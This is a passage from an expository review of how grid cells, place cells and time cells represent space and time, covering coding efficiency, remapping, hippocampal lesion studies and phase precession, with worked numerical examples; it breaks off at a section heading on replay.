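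Sreenivasan and Fiete (2011) compared the grid code with a classical population code, in which every cell has one preferred value, as an idealised place cell does. They used Fisher information, which measures how sharply the cells' activity changes with position and so how precisely an ideal observer could estimate position. If both codes have the same number of cells, with equally wide tuning relative to their period, the grid code has (*R*/λ)² times as much Fisher information, where *R* is the range covered and λ is the typical grid spacing. For a range of 10 metres and a spacing of 50 centimetres, that is 400 times as much. The grid code does not turn all of this information into local precision, because some of its modules have to correct large errors.

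The grid code's advantage is greatest when noise enters repeatedly. Sreenivasan and Fiete treated the brightness of each pixel in a picture as a position between 0 and 255, then added noise and decoded the result 20 times in a row. Both codes used 900 neurons per pixel, which the grid code divided among 18 modules. The classical code makes an error of about 6 brightness levels each round, and these errors accumulate to about 27 levels over 20 rounds. Its pictures were badly degraded, while those from the grid code were close to the originals. Path integration has the same structure, since each new estimate of position starts from the last one.

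Sreenivasan and Fiete also proposed a circuit that could correct these errors. Each of its readout cells, which resemble place cells, receives input from the grid cells that are active together at one position. When one module shifts out of line with the others, the readout cell that best matches the other modules is still the most active. It sends activity back to its grid cells, which moves the faulty module back into line. The circuit can correct only disagreements between modules. An error in the animal's speed signal moves all the modules together, so they still form a valid code and the error goes uncorrected.

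### The ratios between modules

Modules can also be used to measure position more finely, which calls for different spacings. Mathis, Herz and Stemmler (2012), in *Resolution of Nested Neuronal Representations Can Be Exponential*, considered a coarse module that covers the whole environment once, followed by modules with ever smaller periods. Each module narrows down the estimate from the one before. If the periods are 8, 4, 2 and 1 metres, and each module locates the animal to within a fortieth of its period, the coarse module alone is accurate to 20 centimetres and all four together to 2.5 centimetres. The nested code needs four times as many neurons for this eightfold improvement, while place cells with fields of fixed width would need 64 times as many.

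The periods can shrink only so fast from one module to the next. If a period is smaller than the error left by the coarser module, the animal could be in any of several periods, and the finer module's activity does not determine which one. In a simulation with 83 cells per module, Mathis and colleagues set each new period equal to that error, with no safety margin, and adding modules no longer improved the estimate. With a margin of 20 times the error, adding modules did improve it.

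*The Sense of Place* (2013) treats grid modules as digits in a number system whose base is the ratio between successive periods, and finds the base that needs the fewest cells. In two dimensions, a module has to distinguish about *r*² patches within its period if the next module is *r* times finer. The number of modules needed for a given range and resolution is proportional to 1/ln *r*. The total number of cells is therefore proportional to *r*²/ln *r*, which is lowest where ln *r* = 1/2, or *r* = √e ≈ 1.65.

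Early measurements put the ratio between 1.4 and 1.7, according to *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026), a review of theories about why the brain uses grid cells. The agreement with the formula is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that evolution optimised the ratio. The formula gives 5.83 for a ratio of 1.4, 5.44 for 1.65 and 5.77 for 2, so any ratio in this range gives a value within about 7% of the minimum. *Robust and efficient coding with grid cells* notes that researchers disagree on whether the code's efficiency depends on finely tuned parameters.

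It is also unclear whether the spacings form a geometric series, with one constant ratio. In the rat described above, the ratios between neighbouring modules rise steadily, from 1.23 to 1.35 to 1.51. One animal is weak evidence, though, and recording several modules at once is difficult. Dorrell and Whittington add that models based on how the modules develop predict a different kind of series and also fit the measurements well.

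A constant ratio near 1.4 would also make a poor residue code. Since 1.4 is close to √2, the spacing would roughly double every two modules, and modules of 40 and 80 centimetres repeat together every 80 centimetres. Dorrell's theory predicts ratios that avoid such simple relations, with each lattice rotated by a small angle from the next. Experiments have found these small rotations.

### One rule for a step, everywhere

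The results so far show that the grid code is good, but not why the brain would prefer it to other good codes. Dorrell and Whittington's answer depends on path integration. Let *g*(*x*) be the list of all the cells' firing rates at position *x*. An animal that tracks its own movement has to work out *g*(*x* + Δ*x*) from *g*(*x*) and the step Δ*x*. The review concentrates on codes in which a single matrix does this at every position:

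*g*(*x* + Δ*x*) = *W*(Δ*x*) *g*(*x*) for all *x*

The matrix *W* depends on the step but not on the position. In the corridor example, the period-3 module has the activity (0, 0, 1) at position 17. The matrix for one step forward shifts each entry one place to the right and moves the last entry to the front, giving (1, 0, 0). The same matrix works at positions 2, 5 and 44. The full matrix for all 12 cells has three such blocks, one for each module.

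Most codes do not have such a matrix. A 12-cell code for 60 positions needs a matrix whose 144 entries satisfy 720 equations, one for each cell at each position. If each cell fired at a random selection of positions, there would almost certainly be no solution. The animal would then need to learn a separate rule for each combination of active cells, and what it learned in one part of the corridor would not help in another.

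The condition also explains why the cells' activity is periodic. If two units have activity cos *kx* and sin *kx*, moving by Δ*x* rotates the pair through an angle *k*Δ*x*, so the same matrix produces the change at every position. A code that satisfies the condition has to be built from such waves, or Fourier features. Each wave takes up two dimensions, so a small population of cells can hold only a few.

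He and Wu (2027), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, give a different argument for repeating codes. They argue that to apply a rule learned on short inputs to inputs of any length, an animal needs a memory that looks the same from every position in it. A finite memory can do that only if it loops back on itself, so it has to consist of cycles. Cycles of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 states, for example, can distinguish 2,310 moments with 28 units. He and Wu trained a controller with this kind of memory to reverse strings of at most five symbols, then gave it larger cycles, and it reversed a string of a million symbols without error. They built the cycles in by hand and trained only the controller, so the result supports the usefulness of the design but does not show that the brain arrived at it for the same reason.

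### Which code is best for which job

To find the best code under different demands, Dorrell and Whittington minimised a score for how often a code confuses different positions. In their comparison, firing rates cannot be negative, and the total activity is fixed. One version of the score is

*L* = ∬ χ(*x*, *x*′) exp(−|*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x*′)|² / 2σ²) d*p*(*x*) d*p*(*x*′)

The integral runs over all pairs of positions, weighted by how often the animal visits them (*p*) and how much it matters to tell them apart (χ). The exponential is close to 1 if the positions produce nearly the same activity, and close to 0 if the activity differs by much more than σ. Separating an already well-separated pair further barely changes the integral, so optimizing the code mainly separates pairs that are still easy to confuse.

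This score suits a nonlinear readout, in which downstream neurons can respond to a particular combination of active cells. A linear readout can only add up the cells' activity with fixed weights. Scores suited to a linear readout keep rising as a code further separates positions that are already easy to tell apart, so codes that identify a position by a combination of cells raise these scores little.

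If there are more neurons than positions, single-field place cells are best in every case. In the corridor, 60 such cells would give each position its own cell, and a simple matrix would handle steps. With fewer neurons, the result depends on the readout and on whether the animal has to track movement:

| | Linear readout | Nonlinear readout |
|---|---|---|
| No need to track movement | Place cells with one field | Place cells with many irregular fields |
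| Need to track movement | One grid module | Several grid modules |

If the only goal is to represent position accurately, place cells with many irregularly spaced fields generally work better than grid cells, whose fields repeat regularly. In the corridor example, three of the 12 cells are active at any time. There are 220 ways to choose three cells out of 12, but the grid code can use only the 60 that have one active cell in each module. The cells in a module also fail to distinguish the same positions. Every cell in the period-3 module responds the same way at position 17 as at position 20, so adding more cells with that period would not help to tell the two apart. If the cells have irregular fields instead, two positions that one cell cannot distinguish can usually be distinguished by another.

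But irregular fields violate the step condition, so the best code changes when the animal has to track movement. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that grid cells are the most efficient code for path integration, but not for position in general. Theories that ignore movement can be adjusted to produce hexagonal firing patterns, but not a module of identical, shifted lattices. Some produce cells whose lattices are rotated by 30 degrees relative to one another, which nobody has observed.

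The readout matters because distances in the grid code do not match distances in the world. Fiete and colleagues give an example with periods of 17, 18 and 19, where the codes (16, 16, 16) and (16, 17, 18) look alike but stand for positions 16 and 5,813. Over less than one period, similar codes mean nearby positions. Beyond that, no weighted sum of the cells can recover distance, so an animal heading straight home from far away needs further circuitry to convert the code. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (2021) suggests this is a general trade-off between how much a code can hold and how simply its distances relate to distances in the environment.

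The evidence for this account is mixed. According to Dorrell and Whittington, only two theories produce several modules without assuming them, and both use the nonlinear score above, which Dorrell and colleagues devised. None of the theories reproduces all four facts about grid cells, because those that produce several modules leave out conjunctive cells. Artificial networks trained to navigate have developed grid-like units, but researchers dispute what this shows.

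*eLife* published the review with comments from three reviewers, who all thought it overstated the experimental evidence linking grid cells to path integration. Dorrell and Whittington agreed to moderate their claims. One reviewer also questioned the assumption that all lattices within a module are identical. In *Robust variability of grid cell properties within individual grid modules*, Redman, Acosta-Mendoza and colleagues (2025) found small but consistent differences in spacing and orientation among a module's cells, and argue that these improve the encoding of local space. According to the same reviewer, Ismakov, Barak and colleagues (2017) showed in *Grid Cells Encode Local Positional Information* that a grid cell fires more strongly in some of its fields than in others. Both irregularities help distinguish positions that a perfect lattice would confuse. Dorrell and Whittington reply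 that a system that tracks movement only approximately might tolerate such differences, but no one has yet derived them from the theory.

### Three dimensions, and grids that bend

For animals that fly or climb, theories based on a uniform step rule almost always predict several modules of tightly packed three-dimensional lattices. But Dorrell and Whittington report that in recordings, grid cells in three-dimensional space appear to have several fields scattered irregularly through the volume.

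One model treats firing fields as particles that repel each other at short range and attract each other at medium range. On a flat surface they settle into a hexagonal pattern, while in a volume they often jam before forming a regular pattern. The model accounts for both observations, but it has no mechanism that makes different cells adopt shifted copies of the same lattice. In their reply to the reviewers, Dorrell and Whittington cite a 2026 study by Qi and Yartsev in which the three-dimensional activity can be understood as a sequence of two-dimensional projections. If that holds up, a bat could still be using a flat grid whose plane changes as it flies.

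Grids also bend on flat floors. In a trapezoidal enclosure the lattice curves along the walls, and the spacing shrinks near boundaries. Large enclosures often produce uneven grids, which sometimes become regular with experience. Rewards can distort the lattice too. These distortions are awkward for the step rule, because the same step would have to move the bump by different amounts in different places.

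Dorrell and Whittington describe three explanations for the bent grid. It may be the best code for an animal that is more certain of its position in some places than in others. Alternatively, grid cells may combine position with other variables, so that a regular lattice looks distorted when firing is mapped against position. Or walls and other cues may pull the bump back to a set place each time the animal meets them, as boundary cells seem to do when they correct drift. Only the last two are compatible with the step rule, because they leave a regular grid underneath. No model yet connects the two approaches.

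One *eLife* reviewer raised the more basic problem that no one has explained how animals keep at least some track of their movement in large and three-dimensional spaces when the grid is weak or irregular.

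## How place cells form and change between environments

Grid cells fire at many locations, but in a small enclosure a place cell usually fires at only one. Some accounts of how this single field arises start from the signals that reach the cell, and others start from what the hippocampus might be predicting.

### Adding up grid cells

In the simplest account, a place cell adds up input from grid cells with different spacings and fires where their peaks coincide. In the corridor with grid modules of periods 3, 4 and 5, suppose a place cell gets input from the three grid cells that are active at position 17. If it needs all three to fire, it fires at 17 and nowhere else below 60. If any two are enough, it also fires at nine other positions, including 2 and 5. In a corridor of 20 positions, the cell has one field if it needs all three inputs and three unevenly spaced fields if it needs only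 two.

Pettersen, Schøyen and colleagues point out in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* that place cells mature before grid cells in young rodents, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that place fields arise from grid cell input. Silencing the hippocampus also disrupts the grid pattern, so the influence runs at least partly from the hippocampus to the grid cells. In 2014 Hales and colleagues removed the whole medial entorhinal cortex, where the grid cells are, from both sides of rats' brains. Some hippocampal cells still fired in particular places, but their fields were nearly twice as broad and less stable over time. Grid cells therefore seem to make place fields narrower and more stable without being necessary for them.

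### Boundaries, and places that look alike

Boundary cells could supply the missing input. Suppose a place cell gets input from two boundary cells, one that fires most 30 centimetres from the west wall and another that fires most 70 centimetres from the east wall. In a box 100 centimetres long, both inputs peak at the same spot, so the place cell has one compact field. If the box is lengthened to 140 centimetres, one input peaks 30 centimetres from the west wall and the other 70, so the field stretches between the two points or splits.

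O'Keefe and Burgess saw such stretching in 1996. The account also explains why, as Barry and colleagues reported in 2006, adding a wall can give a cell a second field, as far from the new wall as the first field is from the old one.

A place cell with only boundary inputs can fire in several places that have similar surroundings. For example, if a cross-shaped wall divides a square room into four equal quarters, the cell can fire at corresponding spots in more than one quarter. Johnson, Ghizawi and Minai (2026), in *The Role of Grid Cells in Reducing Spatial Aliasing*, tested whether grid input solves this problem. Their simulated robot explored three environments, each 20 metres square: an open room, a room with a central cross and a maze. Its place cells learned by a competitive rule, which strengthens connections between cells that are active together while inhibition keeps most place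 cells quiet. Adding 400 grid cells cut the confusion between separate places by 94 to 99%, with the largest improvement in the room with the cross.

However, Johnson and colleagues calculated the grid cells' activity directly from the robot's true position, so their simulation shows how much a perfect position signal adds to boundary input. A real grid drifts and relies on walls for correction, which could be ambiguous in a symmetrical room.

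### Predicting the next sensation

Another account is that the hippocampus learns to predict what the animal will sense next. Suppose a corridor has two identical doors, one with food behind it and the other with a blank wall. Because the doors look the same, a network can correctly predict what is behind each one only if it is in a different state at each door. A unit that is active at only one of the doors has a place field.

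Recordings from mice fit this idea. Lab Manager's *How the Brain Builds Mental Maps of the World* describes a study in which researchers at the Janelia Research Campus followed thousands of hippocampal neurons for days and weeks while mice learned two virtual corridors. At first the neurons' activity was nearly the same in both corridors. It became more different as the mice learned, even along stretches where the corridors looked identical.

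The senses alone do not account for most place fields. *A deep reinforcement learning account of competition and integration* lists smell, taste, sound, touch and vision among the signals that affect place cells. But in a virtual-reality experiment by Chen and colleagues, vision alone was enough for only about 25% of place cells. The paper also argues that place cells emerge to serve the task at hand, so finding them does not prove that an animal has a cognitive map.

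### Predicting future places

In 2017 Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman proposed that place cells encode predictions about the animal's future locations. They borrowed the successor representation from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward. This representation is a matrix *M* whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the expected number of visits to place *j*, starting from place *i* and including the present moment. Each visit is discounted by a factor γ for every step into the future.

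If *T* holds the probabilities of moving from each place to each other place in one step, then *T*² holds them for two steps, and so on. Adding up all the steps gives

*M* = *I* + γ*T* + γ²*T*² + … = (*I* − γ*T*)⁻¹

where *I* is the identity matrix, which counts the present place once.

For example, a rat runs along a track through places A, B and C, always in that order, and the experimenter lifts it out at C. From A it moves to B with probability 1, from B to C with probability 1, and from C it goes nowhere. With γ = 0.5, *M* is:

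| Rat is at | Cell for A | Cell for B | Cell for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In this theory each column is the tuning curve of one place cell. The cell for B is half active at A and silent at C, so its field extends backwards along the track. Real place fields also become skewed when rats run repeatedly in one direction. If the rat instead turns back at the ends and goes either way from B with equal probability, the column for B becomes 0.67, 1.33, 0.67. The field is then symmetrical because the rat reaches B equally often from both sides.

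Multiplying *M* by the list of rewards gives the value of starting at each place. With one unit of food at C on the one-way track, A, B and C are worth 0.25, 0.5 and 1. If the food moves to B, the values become 0.5, 1 and 0, and the animal doesn't have to relearn *M*. But if a door closes between B and C, *T* changes, and the old *M* is wrong until the animal has learned the new transitions.

The theory also explains why fields bend around obstacles, since two spots on either side of a barrier are close in straight-line distance but many steps apart. Models based on boundary inputs also predict changes near obstacles, so this observation is not enough to choose between the two explanations.

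### Many fields, and fields near goals

In spaces larger than the usual laboratory enclosure, which is a metre or two across, a place cell often has many fields at irregular distances. Eliav and colleagues (2021) found that in bats flying through a 200-metre tunnel, place fields ranged from 0.6 to 32 metres in length, and the fields of a single cell could differ twentyfold in size. This arrangement is close to the code that represents position best when the same cells don't also have to track the animal's movement. It is harder to reconcile with the simplest form of the successor representation, in which each cell has one preferred place.

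Place fields do not cover a space evenly. Hollup and colleagues found in 2001 that they accumulate near a hidden platform that rats have learned to swim to. Yamazaki (2026) notes that earlier predictive models assumed a fixed and uniform distribution of fields, and offers a model without that assumption. The model receives spatial signals from the medial entorhinal cortex and signals about context and motivation from the neighbouring lateral entorhinal cortex. It learns to reconstruct this mixture from a small number of active units that can only add to the total, and these units develop place fields. A second stage turns them into a predictive map, which a reinforcement learning system uses to reach goals.

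In Yamazaki's simulations, place fields crowd around objects in an open area and around rewards on a track. A unit that summarises its inputs is more likely to form its field where there is a motivational signal, so the model needs no special rule for crowding. A full explanation would also have to cover how the lateral entorhinal cortex comes to signal that a place matters.

Goals do not always rearrange the map. *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* (2026) describes recordings of 1,861 neurons in CA1, the main output region of the hippocampus, from nine rats on a track with ten water wells. The middle goal changed every 4 to 15 trials. The cells' code for position stayed stable across goals, although population activity still differed between journeys to different goals. Perhaps fields crowd around a goal that stays put for days but not one that changes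 every few minutes. The animal's strategy for finding its way may matter as well, since Gobbo, Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues (2026) link it to the form of the map in *Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task*.

### Global and rate remapping

Muller and Kubie (1987) recorded place cells in a grey cylinder with a white card on the wall. When they moved the card around the wall, the cells' firing fields rotated with it. A cell's field in the cylinder did not predict its field in a rectangular box. This change between environments is called global remapping, in which most or all of the place cells gain a field, lose one or fire in an unrelated location.

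In rate remapping, place cells keep their firing locations but change their firing rates. Leutgeb and colleagues showed this in 2005 by changing the colour or shape of a recording box that stayed in one spot in a room. Firing rates changed, often more than tenfold. When the researchers instead put identical boxes in two different rooms, both locations and rates changed, and the two patterns of activity were statistically independent. A place cell's firing rate can therefore carry information about the features of a place while its field still indicates location.

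Global remapping lets one set of cells store many maps because random patterns rarely resemble one another. Suppose a hippocampus has 1,000 place cells and 10 of them fire at any one spot. If each room uses its own random arrangement, a spot in one room shares on average 0.1 active cells with a spot in another. Across 100 rooms with 100 spots each, even the closest match would typically share only two or three of the 10 cells. A memory attached to one pattern, such as "food here", would almost never come back in the wrong room. Alme and colleagues tested this in 2014 by taking rats through eleven rooms, and the maps were all unrelated.

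A drawback of separate maps is that they have no common scale. As *The Contribution of Spatially Tuned Brain Cells to Human Navigation Performance* (2026) points out, an animal cannot infer the distance between two environments from its place cells, so some other mechanism has to connect the maps.

Grid cells may help to cause global remapping. In 2007 Fyhn and colleagues found that grids shift and rotate when place cells remap globally, but stay in place during rate remapping. In the corridor with periods 3, 4 and 5, suppose a new room shifts the period-3 module by one position and leaves the others alone. The inputs to the place cell that fired at 17 would then align at 37, so the cell would stop firing in a 20-position corridor. Another cell, whose field would have been at 57, would fire at 17. A small shift between modules is enough to rearrange the whole map. If all the modules shifted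 together, the place fields would shift with them.

The network that Pettersen and colleagues trained remaps without any grid cells. It receives a simulated animal's velocity and a label for the current environment, and 500 time steps or more of wandering give it the chance to work out where it is. A layer of recurrent units, which feed back on one another, drives a layer of output units. The training does not tell the output units where to fire. Instead, each output unit *i* gets a centre μᵢ, the average location of the animal weighted by the unit's activity *p*ᵢ. The estimate of position is the average of all the centres, again weighted by activity:

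*x̂* = Σᵢ *p*ᵢμᵢ / Σᵢ *p*ᵢ

If units with centres at 1, 2 and 3 metres have activities of 0, 3 and 1, the estimate is 2.25 metres. Training reduces the error in this estimate while a penalty keeps activity low.

Many output units developed single place fields, and most spatially tuned recurrent units fired along boundaries. When the network moved from a square room to one with an added central wall, the output units' old and new maps were no more alike than randomly paired ones. Their old fields returned when the network went back to the square room, and no connections changed during these moves. The boundary units kept their preferred locations and changed mainly in firing rate, with some falling silent, so different sets of them drove the output units in each room. Lengthening the square room stretched the place-like fields and sometimes split them, as in rats.

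These results make boundary cells a plausible source of both place fields and remapping, but the model's design makes some of them more likely. The decoder would give a unit with fields at 1 and 9 metres a centre at 5 metres, where it does not fire, which discourages the multiple fields that real cells have in large spaces. The network also gets the room's identity from the label, whereas an animal has to work it out. *eLife*'s editors judged the modelling solid but thought the link to experimental data needed more development.

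### How far animals need a hippocampus

If place cells are the brain's map, removing them should severely impair navigation. In 1982 Morris and colleagues trained rats to swim to a platform hidden just below the surface of cloudy water. The rats could locate the platform only from landmarks around the room. Rats with hippocampal lesions were badly impaired at this task, though they could still swim to a platform they could see. According to *Behavior is movement only but how to interpret it?*, this experiment was crucial in establishing the belief that rats need the hippocampus for spatial mapping.

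In the 1970s and 1980s, several laboratories removed the cortex and hippocampus from young rats. *Space and Memory (Far) Beyond the Hippocampus*, a 2019 review, reports that these animals could still forage, return to a starting point and learn complex spatial tasks if the experimenters prevented errors.

Two preprints posted in September 2026 have reopened the question. The first, *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus* (Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues, 2026), studied mutant mice born without a hippocampus or most of the neocortex, using a labyrinth that the researchers could rearrange. Within hours, normal mice learned a complex route after a few rewards and applied what they had learned to similar mazes. The mutants could do the same and remembered the task for weeks. Their main deficit was inefficient exploration. *Cognition with and without cortex*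 (Zheng, 2026) reports that they took about three times as long as normal mice to find the reward. Once they had found it, they learned a short route to it in one go.

This shows that a mouse can learn such a maze without a hippocampus, but it remains unclear whether normal mice use theirs to learn it (The Transmitter, *Brain computes spatial location outside hippocampus*, 2026). These animals had lacked a hippocampus since birth, so other regions could have taken over some of its work long before the experiment, even if, as the preprint argues, the remaining brain has little time to reorganise during a few hours in the maze. Lesions in adult mice are a better test of that possibility. *Life without Cortex* (Zheng, Turan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier summary of the project, reports that the researchers repeated some of their experiments on such mice and concludes that mice do not need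 the hippocampus for navigation or learning.

The type of task matters too. An animal can solve a maze of corridors as a series of turns at junctions, but to find the hidden platform it must head for an unmarked point from wherever it starts. Zheng and colleagues think the mice do more than memorise turns, because their computational modelling suggests that normal mice build a model of the maze before they find a reward. But an animal could know which junction leads to which without any sense of distance or direction across open space. Rats may share the mice's ability. *Hippocampal independent complex spatial learning in a large-scale maze* (Wijnen, 2026) reports that rats learned a 9 by 5 metre maze without the hippocampus.

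The Transmitter reports that the second preprint, by an independent team, finds that normal mice carry spatial information throughout the brain. An experiment by researchers at University College London also suggests this. In *Spatial Navigation Engages a Distributed Neural Representation*, van Beest, Terry and colleagues (2025) had mice run along a virtual corridor whose two halves looked and sounded identical. A neuron that responds only to landmarks should fire equally in both halves, so a preference for one half suggests a signal for position. The researchers also varied how far the corridor moved for each turn of the running wheel, which separated position in the corridor from the distance the mouse had run.

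Van Beest and colleagues estimated from 15,694 neurons in 24 mice that position improved the prediction of a neuron's activity in about 13% of cells on average across regions, and in about 15% in the hippocampus. A 2026 poster from the project, also titled *Spatial navigation engages a distributed neural representation*, covers over 20,000 neurons and gives an average across regions of 23% after accounting for sensation, reward and movement. In a June 2026 talk, *Brainwide encoding of mixed navigational signals*, van Beest described the hippocampus as having only a modest surplus of position signals.

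These recordings show which regions carry information about position, but not which regions compute it or which ones the mouse relies on. The cortex could be receiving its position signal from the hippocampus. In another 2026 poster, Demchuk and colleagues report that damage to the upper part of the hippocampus weakens spatial information in the neocortex, which suggests that at least some of that information comes from the hippocampus.

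## How the hippocampus codes time and order

Pastalkova, Itskov and colleagues (2008), in *Internally Generated Cell Assembly Sequences in the Rat Hippocampus*, found that hippocampal cells fired in sequence while rats ran in a wheel. A rat in a wheel stays in one spot and faces one way, so if the cells signalled only place, the few with place fields at the wheel would have fired for the whole run and the others would have stayed quiet. The three rats alternated between the left and right arms of a figure-eight maze and ran in the wheel for 10 or 20 seconds between trips, so they had to remember the last arm while they ran.

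During the memory task, the cells fired in sequence as the rats ran in the wheel. A typical burst lasted about a second and came at the same moment in each trial, and at nearly every moment at least one cell was active. In two control tasks, where the rats ran in the wheel with nothing to remember, most of the active cells fired steadily instead. The order of firing in the memory task also depended on whether the rat was about to turn left or right. In 21 of 25 errors, the sequence matched the arm the rat chose rather than the correct one.

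### Time cells and their widening fields

*Hippocampal “time cells” bridge the gap in memory for discontiguous events* (MacDonald, Lepage and colleagues, 2011) gave these cells their usual name. In the experiment, rats examined one of two objects, waited 10 seconds in an empty compartment and then reached a pot of scented sand. Digging earned a reward if the scent was paired with the object; otherwise, the rat had to refrain from digging. Of 333 neurons from four rats, 175 fired during the wait, mostly at particular moments.

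Cells with later peaks fired for longer. *Internally generated time in the rodent hippocampus is logarithmically compressed* describes the peaks as evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Suppose five cells peak at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds, and each is active from half to twice its peak time. The cell that peaks at 1 second is active for 1.5 seconds, and the one that peaks at 8 seconds is active for 12. Late moments are therefore harder to tell apart, just as a person can easily distinguish 2 seconds from 3 but not 32 from 33. Features that track character counts in a language model similarly widen as the count grows.

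Recordings from epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains suggest that human cells behave similarly. In 2020, Umbach and colleagues reported time cells in people memorising and recalling lists of words. *Human hippocampal and entorhinal neurons encode the temporal structure of experience* (Tacikowski, Kalender and colleagues, 2024) found that neurons gradually came to reflect the order in which pictures followed one another.

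### Time, distance, behaviour or stage of the task

A cell that fires five seconds into a run may be responding to something that changes along with time, such as distance. On a treadmill moving at 20 centimetres per second, a rat has run 1 metre after five seconds. If the speed doubles, a cell that tracks time still fires at five seconds, now after 2 metres, while a cell that tracks distance fires after 1 metre, at 2.5 seconds. Kraus and colleagues varied treadmill speed in 2013 to separate the two. Time and distance both influenced most cells, and a minority followed only one.

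Some slower sequences in the medial entorhinal cortex depend less on the distance an animal runs. *Minute-scale oscillatory sequences in medial entorhinal cortex* reports that they could continue for up to 258 seconds while a mouse on a wheel sat still. The mice completed from 0 to 86 laps during a single sequence.

Behaviour could also explain the firing of time cells, because waiting animals fall into routines. The rats in MacDonald and colleagues' study usually ran to the end of the compartment, came back and then reared against a wall. The researchers therefore compared each cell's firing at the same spot during different seconds of the wait. In 87 of 167 cells, the firing rate changed with time independently of position. Most cells carried information about both time and position, so time cells are largely ordinary hippocampal cells recorded while time passes and place stays the same.

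To test whether cells track elapsed time or the stage of the task, MacDonald and colleagues doubled the wait. A cell that marks elapsed time should still fire at the same second, and one that marks the halfway point should fire after twice as long. Of 80 active cells, 29 kept their timing. The other 51 fell silent, started firing or changed their timing in ways that neither account predicts, which MacDonald and colleagues called re-timing, by analogy with remapping. Proportional stretching was rare (five cells). When the original wait returned, 46 of the 51 cells kept their new pattern, which would not happen if they were a simple clock.

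Some researchers doubt that these cells code time at all. *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?* reviews an earlier wheel experiment in which a few cells fired for as long as the rat ran. Rotating the apparatus by 90 degrees weakened or abolished their firing, so they were probably place cells with fields at the wheel. The review lists six studies of short-term time coding. Only two took context into account, and both found it had a strong influence.

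A more direct challenge comes from *Time cell sequences during delay intervals are not dependent on brain state* (2025). Yuan, Figueroa and colleagues recorded 377 neurons in five rats that alternated between the arms of a maze and waited 10 or 30 seconds between trips, either running on a treadmill or resting. About a tenth of the neurons fired during a limited, consistent part of the wait, and at least 83% of these peaked in the first five seconds. Then a different set of cells switched on and stayed on until the wait ended, whether it lasted 10 seconds or 30. This pattern was the same whether the rats ran or rested.

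The cells' firing also did not predict which way the rat would turn. About 5% of the cells fired differently before left and right turns, as expected by chance, yet the rats chose correctly on 85 to 93% of trials. Rats therefore probably do not use time cells to remember their last turn for half a minute. The choice signal that Pastalkova and colleagues found in 2008 was strongest at the beginning of the wheel run, and Yuan and colleagues found some turn-selective cells in the 10-second trials when they included the rat's entry into the waiting area. Part of the older signal may therefore reflect how the rat arrived. That cannot easily explain the 2008 error trials, in which the firing sequence matched the rat's mistaken choice, but there were few of those.

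### Slow drift in the lateral entorhinal cortex

Time cells start again on every trial, so they don't distinguish an event ten minutes ago from one an hour ago. A slower signal comes from the lateral entorhinal cortex, which lies beside the region that contains the grid cells. *Integrating time from experience in lateral entorhinal cortex* (Tsao, Sugar and colleagues, 2018) showed that overall activity in the lateral entorhinal cortex changes steadily while rats forage, so a decoder can recover the time over scales from seconds to hours. The signal became visible only in the combined activity of hundreds of cells, whereas one grid cell was enough to reveal the code for space (Norwegian SciTech News, *how your brain experiences time*, 2018).

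Such a code can cover many time scales if its cells' activity fades at different speeds. Suppose an event excites three cells, whose activity then decays as exp(−*t*/τ), with τ equal to 10, 100 and 1,000 seconds. After 10 seconds their activity is at 37%, 90% and 99% of its starting level. After 100 seconds it is at about 0%, 37% and 90%. Each combination of levels occurs at only one time after the event. In 2020, Bright and colleagues found cells with a range of decay speeds in the entorhinal cortex of monkeys.

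Cells like these could also produce time cells. Subtracting the activity of a cell with τ = 10 from that of a cell with τ = 20 gives a curve that starts at zero, peaks at about 14 seconds and fades. With τ = 20 and τ = 40, the curve peaks at about 28 seconds and is twice as wide. Shankar and Howard proposed in 2012 that the hippocampus builds time cells in roughly this way, which would explain why time cells that peak later have wider fields.

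The drift depends partly on what the animal experiences, so it is not a clock. When Tsao and colleagues had rats repeat the same laps, the signal that separated one lap from another weakened, while the signal for time within a lap improved. They concluded that the code arises from changing experience, and that events that are too similar are hard to date. Kanter, Lykken and colleagues (2024), in *Event structure sculpts neural population dynamics in the lateral entorhinal cortex*, recorded many hundreds of neurons in that region and found that the activity moved continuously in one direction during sleep as well as foraging, with abrupt shifts at boundaries between events. The drift therefore does not depend entirely on what happens around the animal.

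### Sequences within one theta cycle

Place cells also encode order on a much faster scale, within a single theta cycle of about an eighth of a second. John O'Keefe and Michael Recce found in 1993 that as a rat crosses a place field, the cell's spikes come a little earlier in each successive cycle, an effect called phase precession. The spikes shift by almost a full cycle between the start and the end of the field.

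Suppose three place cells, A, B and C, have fields 40 centimetres long that begin 0, 10 and 20 centimetres along a track. Each cell fires at a phase of 360° × (1 − *d*/40), where *d* is how many centimetres into its field the rat has run. When the rat is at 30 centimetres, the cells fire as follows:

| Cell | Field (cm) | Distance into field (cm) | Phase | Time after cycle starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
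| A | 0–40 | 30 | 90° | 31 ms |
| B | 10–50 | 20 | 180° | 62 ms |
| C | 20–60 | 10 | 270° | 94 ms |

The fields are centred at 20, 30 and 40 centimetres, so in a single cycle the cells represent a point behind the rat, then its present position, then a point ahead. Neuroscientists call this a theta sequence. At 40 centimetres per second, the rat advances 5 centimetres by the next cycle. All three cells then fire 45° earlier in the cycle, still in the order A, B, C.

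The sequence is a copy of the run, compressed about eightfold in time. The rat takes 250 milliseconds to get from the centre of A's field to the centre of B's, but the two cells fire 31 milliseconds apart within the cycle. This may help the animal learn the order, because a connection between two neurons tends to strengthen when one fires a few tens of milliseconds before the other. A gap of 250 milliseconds would be too long.

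Phase precession does not require the animal to move through space. A precessing cell fires at a slightly higher frequency than theta. In the example, each cell gains one full cycle on theta in the second the animal takes to cross the cell's field, so it fires at 9 hertz while theta runs at 8. Pastalkova and colleagues found that cells fired 0.44 hertz faster than theta on average in rats that ran in the wheel during the memory task. In the control tasks, with the same running but nothing to remember, the difference was 0.07 hertz. *Hippocampal ensembles represent sequential relationships among an extended sequence of nonspatial events* reports that theta can also compress sequences of nonspatial events, so that the order of stimuli several seconds apart appears within one theta cycle.

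### Replay at rest

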